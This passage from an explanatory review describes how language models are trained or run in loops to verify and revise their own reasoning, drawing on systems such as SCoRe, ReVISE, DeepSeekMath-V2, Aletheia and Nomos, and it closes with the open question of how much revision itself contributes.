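Models can also be trained to revise, and Bilal and colleagues describe two methods. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several turns to make a model better at correcting itself, while ReVISE teaches a model to decide whether to stop or refine. Mirzaei cites an earlier result in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify its own solutions beat voting. In Mirzaei's own study, a model of that size without that training only matched voting. On this evidence, training can give a model the ability to judge its own work that self-refinement prompts depend on.

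Systems for writing mathematical proofs take this furthest. A vote doesn't work for proofs, and a correct final answer doesn't establish that the argument is sound, so a system has to examine the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model both to write proofs and to check them, in several parts:

1. It trained a verifier to identify problems in a proof.
2. It added a second check on whether those problems were real, because a verifier can invent faults.
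3. It rewarded the proof writer for finding and resolving problems before submitting a proof.
4. It used more computation on verification to label harder proofs automatically, and trained the verifier on those labels.

The second part protects correct proofs, which a model may "repair" in response to an invented fault. The third part trains the model to find faults, and the loop continues as the writer produces proofs that are harder to check. The resulting model did very well on competition mathematics.

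Systems that verify and refine their outputs don't always need special training. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Huang and Yang (2025) reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by running existing public models in a loop of verification and refinement. Aletheia, a later system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses separate agents to generate, verify and revise solutions, and has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

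These results are much stronger than those in studies of simple revision prompts, and they are strong evidence that at least some models can correct their own reasoning. But they don't show how much revision contributes, because the systems also generate many candidates and use a lot of compute to check them. Nomos, another system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition by generating solutions in parallel, scoring them and consolidating the best, without revising them in response to feedback. To isolate the value of revision, researchers would need to compare repairing rejected proofs with writing new ones, using the same model, verifier and amount of compute.
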